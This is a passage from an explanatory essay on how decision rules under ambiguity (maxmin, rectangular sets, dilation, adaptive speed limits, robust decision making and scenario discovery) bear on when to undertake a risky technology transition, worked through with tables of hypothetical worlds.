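Economists who want to avoid these reversals usually require the set of models to be rectangular, a condition that Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider introduced in 2003. Epstein and Ji (2019), in *Optimal Learning under Robustness and Time-Consistency*, explain it as pasting models together. When a planner updates each model separately, her worst case may come from different models depending on the news, but her original plan assumed a single worst model throughout. To make the set rectangular, she adds every model she can build by following one member of the set up to some date and then switching to another.

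For Worlds 1 and 4, the most important new model follows World 4 while society waits and World 1 when it makes the transition. This model has a high hazard and slow safety progress, so it is equivalent to World 3 for this decision. The maxmin date becomes 20 years and does not change after that, because World 3 remains the worst case however long society has survived.

But the planner now bases her decision on a model that none of her advisers believes. If she had excluded World 3 because she thought dangers and safety methods arise together, the pasted model leaves out that link. Adding the model makes sense if conditions could really change from one world to the other. If the hazard and the speed of safety progress share a lasting cause, adding it only keeps her plan consistent.

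### Should the planner be consistent?

The next table compares the main responses when only Worlds 1 and 4 are possible.

| Approach | Crossing year | Success probability in World 1 | Success probability in World 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replan every year | 118 | 0.85 | 0.31 |
| Bind herself to the original plan | 33 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Best consistent plan | 38 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Make the set rectangular | 20 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
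| Bayesian with equal weights | 18 | 0.64 | 0.82 |

Binding herself to the planned date gives the planner the best guarantee by her original standard. But a government that sets a crossing date 33 years ahead can't easily bind its successors. They would have a reasonable argument for delay, because the best date under the same maxmin rule would by then be year 54.

Epstein and Ji think a rule for rational decisions should be consistent over time. They see no reason to recommend a rule that makes people abandon their own plans and then to advise those people to outmanoeuvre their future selves. The one exception they allow is that a planner should plan again if something happens that she had never considered. Auster and Kellner don't dispute this as advice, but they want to describe how ambiguity affects behaviour, so they keep the inconsistency and study its effects.

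Another approach keeps the original set but changes how the planner updates it. Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff have proposed rules that update the set so that the original plan stays optimal. The updated beliefs then depend on the plan and the options that were available, as well as the evidence.

In the receding example, the planner starts with every possible weighting of Worlds 1 and 4. To keep to year 33, she would have to stop considering, by year 20, any weighting that gives World 1 more than about two thirds. Dropping those weightings is hard to justify as a response to evidence, because surviving for 20 years is evidence for World 1. It makes more sense as a way of honouring a commitment to the original plan. A planner who thinks her original reasoning was sound could accept it for that reason, but she shouldn't describe the remaining weightings as what she has learned from the evidence.

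### When a test leaves the planner less certain

The only evidence considered so far has been that society survived. A society could also test the technology before using it. A Bayesian never expects to be worse off for having seen a free test result, since she can always ignore it. But for someone who uses a set of probabilities instead of a single one, a result can widen the range of those probabilities, an effect known as *dilation*.

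Suppose the planner knows that a system has a 50 percent chance of being safe. A free test reports either "safe" or "unsafe", but she knows only that the report is correct with a probability between 10 and 90 percent. After either report, the chance that the system is safe could be anything from 10 to 90 percent, so she has gone from a definite probability to a wide range.

Dilation can lead her to refuse the test. Suppose giving up the system for good is worth as much to her as a 30 percent chance of success. Without the test, she launches, because 50 percent is better than 30. After either report, the lowest chance of success is 10 percent, so she gives up. She can foresee this, and she now prefers launching to giving up, so she would rather not see the report.

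A Bayesian who thinks the report is as likely to be wrong as right would ignore it. The maxmin planner could do the same if she could commit in advance to launching regardless of its findings. This is therefore another case in which she won't carry out her plan.

Auster, Che and Mierendorff (2023), in *Prolonged Learning and Hasty Stopping*, note that critics object to full Bayesian updating because it can imply that "all news is bad news". As described earlier, Al-Najjar and Weinstein similarly complain that ambiguity-averse people avoid information.

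### Refusing to learn, even with consistent plans

A rectangular set removes the changes of mind, but it can still make a planner unwilling to learn. Epstein and Ji extend Ellsberg's two-urn problem by letting a person watch a noisy signal before betting. The signal's average trend equals the proportion of red balls in the unknown urn, and each moment of watching takes money or mental effort.

For some values of the cost and the ambiguity, the best choice is to bet on the known urn without watching at all. If watching for a while is best, the person never bets on the known urn afterwards. Epstein and Ji suggest that the first result could explain experiments in which some people ignored a chance to learn about an ambiguous urn, even when learning had no visible cost. It also weakens the common assumption that ambiguity will fade once people can learn.

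They find a similar result for a statistician who has a set of priors and collects data to choose between two hypotheses. If every Bayesian with a prior in that set would stop collecting, she should stop too. But she may also stop when all of them would continue. Each Bayesian uses one fixed prior, while the statistician's enlarged set includes models that combine the worst parts of several priors, so further data may look less valuable to her than to any of them.

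Epstein and Ji conclude that checking a testing programme by repeating a Bayesian analysis with several different priors overstates the value of more data to a decision maker who wants robustness. Even if every prior recommends another round of tests, the case for testing may therefore not be robust. The result could equally be a reason to doubt the rule, since the enlarged set may contain models that nobody finds plausible.

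### Testing too long and stopping too soon

Auster, Che and Mierendorff keep the original set and let the decision maker change her mind. In one of their examples, the head of a biotech company looks for proof that a new drug works. The proof will arrive at a random time if the drug works and never if it doesn't. Testing costs money, and at any moment she can stop and choose between two irreversible actions, such as developing the drug or dropping it.

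A Bayesian tests until the lack of proof convinces her the drug probably doesn't work, and then drops it. Someone with a range of priors guards against the worst case, which changes as she tests. Early on, she fears the drug is useless and she is wasting money. When she is about to drop it, she fears it works and she has just been unlucky, so she continues well past the point where she had planned to stop.

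If she is far-sighted, she expects this and may stop much earlier, often before a Bayesian would think it reasonable. At each moment she stops with some probability, because randomising protects her against both fears. Auster and colleagues find that more ambiguity spreads out her stopping times, so her decisions depend less on whether the drug works.

This can happen only if neither state is worse than the other under every action. Otherwise, as Auster and colleagues point out, the planner behaves like a Bayesian with the most pessimistic prior in her range. Many safety tests are of this simpler kind. If a dangerous system is never better than a safe one, whether or not society launches it, the planner always fears that the system is dangerous.

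The more complicated pattern can arise when the safety of the transition is linked to the background hazard. In World 4, waiting is dangerous and the transition soon becomes safe, while in World 1 the reverse is true. A planner testing to find out which world is real could therefore test for too long, or stop too soon in trying to avoid that.

### Repeated safety tests

Bostrom models a launch decision in which a planner learns from safety tests. When the system first becomes available, its risk of causing a catastrophe could be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent, and the planner considers these equally likely. Safety work then lowers the risk, quickly at first and more slowly later. Researchers test the system each time the risk has fallen by another 20 percent of its previous level. The probability that the system fails a test equals its current risk. After each test, the planner updates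 her probabilities by Bayes' rule and decides whether to launch or continue the safety work.

By the first test, the average risk is 40 percent. A pass lowers it to about 24 percent, and a failure raises it to about 64 percent. The best policy is to launch early if the system keeps passing and delay if it keeps failing. Bostrom finds that testing improves the expected outcome, sometimes by shortening the wait and sometimes by lowering the risk at launch. The improvement in his model is small, partly because the tests are infrequent and not very sensitive.

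The next table shows the results of the same tests for two maxmin planners. One considers every weighting of the seven risk levels and updates each one by Bayes' rule. The other uses the likelihood threshold, with c set to one tenth.

| Result of the first two tests | Bayesian's average risk | Worst-case risk, every weighting kept | Worst-case risk, poor fits dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two passes | 13% | 63% | 51% |
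| Two failures | 56% | 63% | 63% |

The first maxmin planner learns nothing from the tests, because one of her weightings puts all its probability on a starting risk of 99 percent, and Bayes' rule can't change that. By the second test, safety work alone has lowered that risk to 63 percent. The planner who drops poor fits learns from two passes, because they rule out the two highest starting risks, but she still acts on a risk almost four times the Bayesian's average.

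For a maxmin planner, the value of a testing programme depends on what she was willing to rule out before it began. If every weighting had to give each risk level at least a small probability, she would learn gradually from the results. The Bayesian learns faster but relies on a uniform prior over seven levels that Bostrom chose to cover a wide range. If most systems of this kind were very dangerous, two passes would be much less reassuring.

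Bostrom concludes that once tests can provide information, a planner should replace a fixed launch date with a policy that responds to the results. He adds that testing has value only if the people in charge are willing to let the results affect the launch.

### A speed limit instead of a date

A regulator often has to influence a company that controls the technology and knows more about it than she does. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) consider a company that can gradually scale up a technology but can't reverse any step. The technology is either good or bad for society. The company and the regulator can learn which it is by scaling it up, which is risky, or by waiting, which delays the benefits.

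The regulator doesn't know how the firm learns or exactly what it wants. She can use taxes, subsidies or bans, and can base them on how far the firm has scaled up and what she has learned. She wants the rule that gives society the best guaranteed outcome across all the ways the firm might learn and all the preferences it might have.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that an adaptive speed limit achieves this. At each date, the regulator works out how far she would have scaled up the technology if she controlled it directly and had only her own information. She forbids the firm from exceeding that level and neither taxes nor rewards it for staying below. She revises the limit as new evidence arrives.

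No rule can guarantee the regulator a better result than her own best plan, because the firm might know nothing that she doesn't. The speed limit never does worse than that plan. In the model, the firm is always at least as eager as society to scale up. If it stays below the limit, it must expect to gain from holding back, and Koh and Sanguanmoo show that society then gains too.

They also prove that, if the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only time-consistent rule with the best guarantee. A rule is time-consistent if, whatever has happened so far, the regulator can't replace the rest of it with something that is at least as good for society whichever firm she faces, and better for society with some firms. Other rules can match the guarantee at the start, but at some point she would have reason to abandon them. The adaptive speed limit therefore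 doesn't require her to bind her successors.

The proof depends on several assumptions:

- There is one firm, so no rival can overtake it.
- The firm learns at least as much as the regulator and is no more cautious than society.
- The regulator can observe how far the firm has scaled up and can enforce the limit.
- The regulator and the firm start with the same prior about whether the technology is good.

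Koh and Sanguanmoo extend the result to the case where a bad technology can become good over time, which is the closest their model comes to safety progress. They allow this change to be slower when the firm has already scaled up further. If the technology has only two levels, before and after the transition, the speed limit becomes the earliest date on which the firm may make the transition, and the regulator moves that date as she learns.

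Such a rule could let the crossing date respond to evidence without the endless postponement in Worlds 1 and 4. But it avoids the postponement because the regulator is Bayesian about the technology itself and faces ambiguity only about the firm's knowledge and motives. To set the limit, she needs a prior over how dangerous the technology is and how quickly safety work will make it safer. If she replaced that prior with a set of models and updated each one separately, her limit could recede the way the planner's date does.

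## How can one find the conditions under which a delay strategy fails?

Most of the rules considered so far use a prior or a set of models to choose a date. *Robust decision making* instead starts with a proposed plan, such as launching in year 20, and searches for futures in which that plan does badly. People can use it without first agreeing on how likely those futures are. Lempert and Popper trace the method to the early 1990s at RAND, an American research organisation. They were working separately on problems such as climate change and eastern Europe's move from communism to markets, while their colleague Steve Bankes was asking how imperfect computer models could inform policy.

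### The method step by step

Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, apply the method to policies whose effects last for decades. An analyst goes through these steps:

1. List the available actions, the facts that the decision maker can't control, the standards for judging outcomes, and the model that connects them. In the timing decision, these are the launch date, the values of h and k, the success probability, and the formula for V(T).
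2. Simulate each plan in hundreds to millions of plausible futures, without weighting the futures by probability.
3. Pick a promising plan and have the computer search for futures in which it does badly.
4. Revise the plan to deal with those futures and test it again.
5. Describe the futures in which the best plan still fails, so that decision makers can judge whether to accept the gamble.

Considering many futures keeps the analyst from relying on a single forecast. In 1893, a press association asked 74 commentators to describe American life in the 1990s. One foresaw businesses communicating by electric transmission, and another thought three hours would be a long day's work. As Lempert and colleagues point out, nobody in 1893 could have known which of them to believe. But a diverse set of forecasts may still include something important about what actually happens.

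The method looks for a plan that does reasonably well compared with the alternatives in a wide range of futures, rather than the plan that does best under the planner's best guess. In the central case of the timing model, for example, the best wait is 37 years. Suppose a planner considers any success probability of at least 0.7 good enough, and tests different waits in nine futures that combine three hazards with three rates of safety progress. The 37-year wait is good enough in five of them, while a 20-year wait is good enough in six.

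### Finding where a 20-year wait fails

The table gives the success probability of a launch in year 20, with a starting risk of one half.

| | k = 0.02 | k = 0.063 | k = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| h = 0.001 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.97 |
| h = 0.0032 | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| h = 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The plan falls short in exactly the three futures where k is 0.02. (The 0.70 in the bottom row is just above the threshold.) This pattern is easy to see in a table of nine futures, but not in thousands of futures that differ in a dozen ways. *Scenario discovery* automates the search. *Supporting Robust Decisions with Classification and Data-Mining Algorithms* (Bryant, 2009) describes it as using algorithms to identify conditions that may lead to unacceptable outcomes, so that decision makers can hedge against them.

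The usual algorithm is the patient rule induction method, or PRIM. It starts with a box that contains every simulated future, then tries cutting off a slice with the highest or lowest values of one input. According to the documentation of TMIP-EMAT, a tool for exploring transport models, the algorithm compares all the possible cuts, makes the one that most improves the concentration of interesting outcomes in the box, and repeats. It is called "patient" because each slice is small.

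At first, the plan fails in three of the nine futures in the box. Cutting off the column with k at 0.2 leaves three failures among six futures, a higher share than any other cut would leave. Cutting off the column with k at 0.063 leaves only the three failures, so the algorithm stops. The resulting rule is that the plan fails if k is 0.02.

In 2010, Benjamin Bryant and Robert Lempert proposed three ways to judge such a box, and *REDS* (2019) adopts them under slightly different names. *Coverage* is the share of all failures that the box contains. *Density* is the share of futures in the box that are failures. *Interpretability* is higher when the box restricts fewer inputs. The rule for the 20-year wait has full coverage and density and restricts only one input.

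Larger problems usually involve trade-offs. EMA Workbench's software tutorial, *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, imitates an analysis by Bryant and Lempert. It uses 882 simulated futures, of which 89 are of interest. The first box has a density of 100 percent, but it covers only 51 percent of the interesting cases and restricts six inputs, which is more than most decision makers could remember.

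PRIM can also mislead because, according to *A generalized many objective optimization approach for scenario discovery* (2018), it may settle on a box that is only locally best and tends to overfit, treating accidents of the sample as real patterns. One safeguard is to calculate, for each condition, the probability that the box would contain at least as many failures by chance if that condition made no difference. In the example, a third of all futures are failures, so the probability that three independent draws would all be failures is 1 in 27.

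### Moving the threshold

If the planner requires a success probability of 0.75, the plan also fails when h is 0.01 and k is 0.063, so a single box can no longer describe the failures exactly.

| Condition for failure | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|
| k is 0.02 | 75% | 100% |
| k is 0.063 or less | 100% | 67% |
| k is 0.063 or less, and h is 0.01 | 50% | 100% |

PRIM would choose the first box and could then look for a second among the remaining futures. The two boxes together would describe all four failures, but the explanation would be longer. A planner who mainly wants to avoid missing a failure might prefer the second row, even though a third of the futures it describes are safe.

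Raising the threshold from 0.7 to just 0.71 adds the same fourth failure, and lowering it to 0.65 removes the failure with the lowest hazard.

### Changing the plan when evidence arrives

No fixed launch date reaches 0.7 in more than six of the nine futures. Waits of 18 to 23, 30 to 35 and 57 to 72 years all reach it in six, but they fail under different conditions. A 20-year wait fails if safety progress is slow, whatever the hazard. A 60-year wait fails if the hazard is high, whatever the rate of progress. This suggests launching in year 20 unless progress has been slow, in which case the launch would wait until year 60.

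| Plan | Futures reaching 0.7 | Where it fails | Lowest success probability | Average success probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch in year 20 | 6 | k is 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.76 |
| Launch in year 33 | 6 | h is more than a tenth of k | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| Launch in year 60 | 6 | h is 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.73 |
| Launch in year 20, or in year 60 if k is 0.02 | 8 | h is 0.01 and k is 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.78 |

(PRIM would have trouble with the second row because it sets limits on each input separately, while the failures of the 33-year wait depend on the ratio of the two. Some variants rotate the axes first to find such patterns.)

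Lempert and colleagues find that robust plans are often adaptive in this way. An adaptive plan includes *signposts*, observations that warn of the need to change strategy. In the example, the signpost is the transition risk in year 20, which would be 34 percent with slow progress, 14 percent at the middle rate and 1 percent with fast progress.

The plan depends on reading the signpost correctly, which would be hard with safety tests as coarse as those in Bostrom's model. If the planner mistakes fast progress for slow progress in World 4, she waits until year 60 and her chance of success falls from 0.81 to 0.55. If she makes the opposite mistake in World 1, she launches in year 20 with a 0.65 chance of success instead of the 0.80 she would have had by waiting.

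The one remaining failure is World 3, where no date gives a success probability above 0.54. To do better, the planner would have to lower the hazard or speed up safety research. The adaptive plan has a success probability of 0.47 there, which is lower than that of a fixed 20-year wait.

This is the gamble that the last step of the method describes. If progress is slow, launching in year 60 instead of year 20 raises the chance of success by 15 percentage points at the lowest hazard and 8 at the middle one, but lowers it by 8 at the highest. Waiting is therefore worthwhile unless the highest hazard has about an even chance or more of being the true one. The planner still has to judge that probability, but this is much easier than specifying a full prior.

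### An application to sustainable development

Lempert and colleagues demonstrate the whole method on global sustainable development over the twenty-first century. A group of RAND experts stood in for stakeholders with different opinions. The team generated the futures with a modified version of Wonderland, a simple model of the economy, population and environment. Two of the main unknowns were how fast the world economy would grow and how far growth would decouple from environmental damage. The team ranked the results by four measures, each reflecting different values.

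The analysts first tried fixed policies, ranging from staying on the present course to a crash effort to protect the environment, but none was robust. They then tried policies that set a milestone and adjusted to meet it. They used a computer to search for the future in which one of these, No Increase, performed worst, and used the result to design a better policy, Safety Valve. Safety Valve sets environmental targets ten years ahead and adjusts policy every year to meet them, as long as the cost stays within limits. According to Popper, Lempert and Bankes (2005) in *Shaping the Future*, such a valve ensures that emissions fall without the reductions becoming too expensive.

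Safety Valve did well compared with the alternatives on all four measures over a wide range of futures. The analysts then asked the stand-in stakeholders to invent surprises that broke with current trends, added these to the model, and tested the policy again. Finally, they examined the few futures in which it still did badly. They present the study as a demonstration and make no policy recommendations, because it lacked the detail and public participation that real decisions would need.

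Other analysts have used these methods for more immediate decisions. *Uncertain Futures* describes how analysts used scenario discovery in the 2013 California Water Plan, testing how well other strategies would supply cities, farms and rivers in a scenario for the Central Valley. *Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, Warren et al., 2016) applies robust decision making to the mix of munitions a military should buy, and reports one strategy that was robust over a wide range of futures.

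A risky transition leaves less room for adaptation than any of these. A government can relax an emissions target that proves too expensive, or order different munitions next year, but it can't withdraw from a transition once it has begun. It has to do all its adapting beforehand, while the background hazard continues.

### Do different measures of robustness agree?

The adaptive plan reaches 0.7 in the most futures and has the highest average, but maxmin ranks it behind the fixed waits of 20 and 33 years because of its score in World 3. *Robustness Metrics*, by McPhail, Maier and colleagues, examines how common such conflicts are in practice by taking pairs of plans from three water-management problems and counting how often two measures agree about which plan is more robust.

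The problems are the water supply of southern Adelaide in Australia (72 plans and 125 futures), the operation of Lake Como in Italy (19 plans and 28 futures), and flood protection on an invented river based on part of the Rhine (11 plans and 3,000 futures). The table shows the percentage of pairs on which the measures agree.

| Measures compared | Adelaide: supply | Como: flooding | Como: irrigation | River: damage | River: casualties |
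|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maxmin and minimax regret | 46 | 98 | 90 | 98 | 89 |
| Maxmin and equal-weight average | 41 | 95 | 90 | 98 | 100 |
| Minimax regret and equal-weight average | 95 | 95 | 94 | 100 | 89 |
| Worst case and best case | 49 | 49 | 68 | 95 | 82 |

Maxmin usually agrees with the other rules, but not in Adelaide. Many of the Adelaide plans do not meet demand in any year of their worst future, so maxmin ranks them as equal. This is a real example of the hopeless model problem. Minimax regret and the equal-weight average can still rank those plans, and they agree 95 percent of the time.

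McPhail and colleagues say that two measures tend to agree if they process the results in similar ways, or if one plan does better than the other in nearly every future. Launch dates rarely meet the second condition. In the test worlds, the ranking of any two waits between 12 and 118 years reverses between World 1 and World 4. The choice of measure should therefore matter more here than it did for Lake Como's floods.

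The comparison leaves out the *domain criterion*, the share of futures in which a plan is good enough. But McPhail and colleagues cite an earlier study by Herman and colleagues, which found that the choice between threshold and regret measures could significantly affect which plan a water utility would prefer. They recommend threshold measures when there is a real constraint, such as a city's need not to run out of water. A planner choosing a launch date has no such threshold, because a success probability of 0.69 is hardly different from one of 0.71. She would do better to look at several measures at once, as Kwakkel, Eker and Pruyt also recommend in *How robust is a robust policy?* after comparing five.

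### The approach in AI policy

RAND has since applied some of these ideas to artificial general intelligence (AGI) in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026). The report defines AGI as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. It advises governments to use forecasts to build scenarios, and to prepare for those that are plausible and serious without waiting for agreement on how likely they are. Defence planners already prepare this way for a conflict over Taiwan.

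The review separates investments that are useful on any timeline, such as technical expertise and the ability to evaluate AI systems, from policies that make sense only if AGI arrives early or only if it arrives late. It also recommends concrete triggers for reassessing plans. For example, planners should revise the assumptions behind their longer timelines if AI systems substantially automate more than half of AI research.

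Sarma and colleagues are more cautious about "trip wires" that would set off a response automatically. AI systems have already passed professional examinations and reached the top of difficult benchmarks without any dramatic change in policy. People find it hard to specify thresholds in advance and disagree about their importance once they are reached. The review therefore treats its indicators as a basis for continuing assessment. This protects a government from acting on a misleading test result, but it also makes the signposts easier to ignore. The adaptive plan in the timing example works only if, when progress is slow, someone actually waits until year 60.

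The review is, by its own description, a synthesis of published forecasting literature, so it supports its claim that certain investments are robust by argument rather than by simulating policies in many futures as the 2003 study did. Language models drafted most of the text, which the researchers directed and checked. Gan's comparison of AI safety budgets is closer to the 2003 study's method because it tests many rules without weighting the possible safety technologies. His productivity threshold for safety research is also a condition for failure, although he derived it with algebra rather than a search algorithm.

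### Do the futures contain hidden probabilities?

Robust decision making avoids assigning probabilities to the futures at the start, but someone still has to choose which futures to simulate. If an analyst draws h and k evenly from the ranges in the test worlds, a launch in year 20 falls short of 0.7 in about 13 percent of futures. The figure is about 26 percent if she draws them evenly on a logarithmic scale, and 33 percent on the nine-future grid. A report that the plan "succeeds in 87 percent of futures" would sound like a probability of success, but the percentage depends on an arbitrary choice of futures.

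Coverage, density and the average in the table of plans all depend on how the scenarios are selected. McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2020) note in *Impact of scenario selection on robustness* that water planners face this problem too, since they can select scenarios in many ways. The threshold has a similar effect because it determines which differences between plans count.

Lempert and colleagues would reply that they assemble the futures as a "challenge set" for testing plans, and don't intend the share of successes as a forecast. This reply justifies using the futures to find the conditions under which a plan fails. With a starting risk of one half, the 20-year plan always falls short when k is below 0.028 and never does when k is above 0.062, no matter how the analyst samples the futures. Between those values, the result depends on the hazard. But the reply doesn't justify choosing the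 plan that succeeds in more futures, because counting successes gives every simulated future the same weight.

Defenders also argue that the alternatives require analysts to specify more in advance. *Robust policy analysis for complex open systems* argues that methods that must start from a fixed model, a value function and prior probabilities are of limited use for systems that nobody can describe that completely. An analyst can at least repeat the search with other ranges and thresholds and report which conclusions change. In the timing example, the analyst would still find that slow progress makes a 20-year wait dangerous, but the count of six successes would change.

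### What if the model leaves out the real cause of failure?

The nine futures all have a starting risk of one half. If the starting risk could also be 10 or 90 percent, there are 27 futures, and the 20-year wait falls short of 0.7 in eight of them. The wait never fails at a starting risk of 10 percent, even with slow progress, but at 90 percent it fails in five futures out of nine, including the central case. The rule that the plan fails when k is 0.02 now has a coverage of 75 percent and a density of 67 percent. The rule looked perfect before only because the analyst had fixed the starting risk at one half.

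This mistake is easy to correct because the formula already contains the starting risk. But a search can't find a failure whose cause isn't in the model. For example, the nine-future grid won't show a failure caused by institutions decaying during a long wait or by a rival making the transition first.

The main remedy Lempert and colleagues offer is to invite people with different views to suggest surprises, as the sustainability study did. They hope that a varied enough set of futures will contain one close enough to what happens to be useful for designing policy. This is more plausible for an unexpected value of a known quantity than for a new kind of event. The invited critics can add only what they can imagine, so the search, like any list of possible catastrophes, can miss events that none of them thought of.
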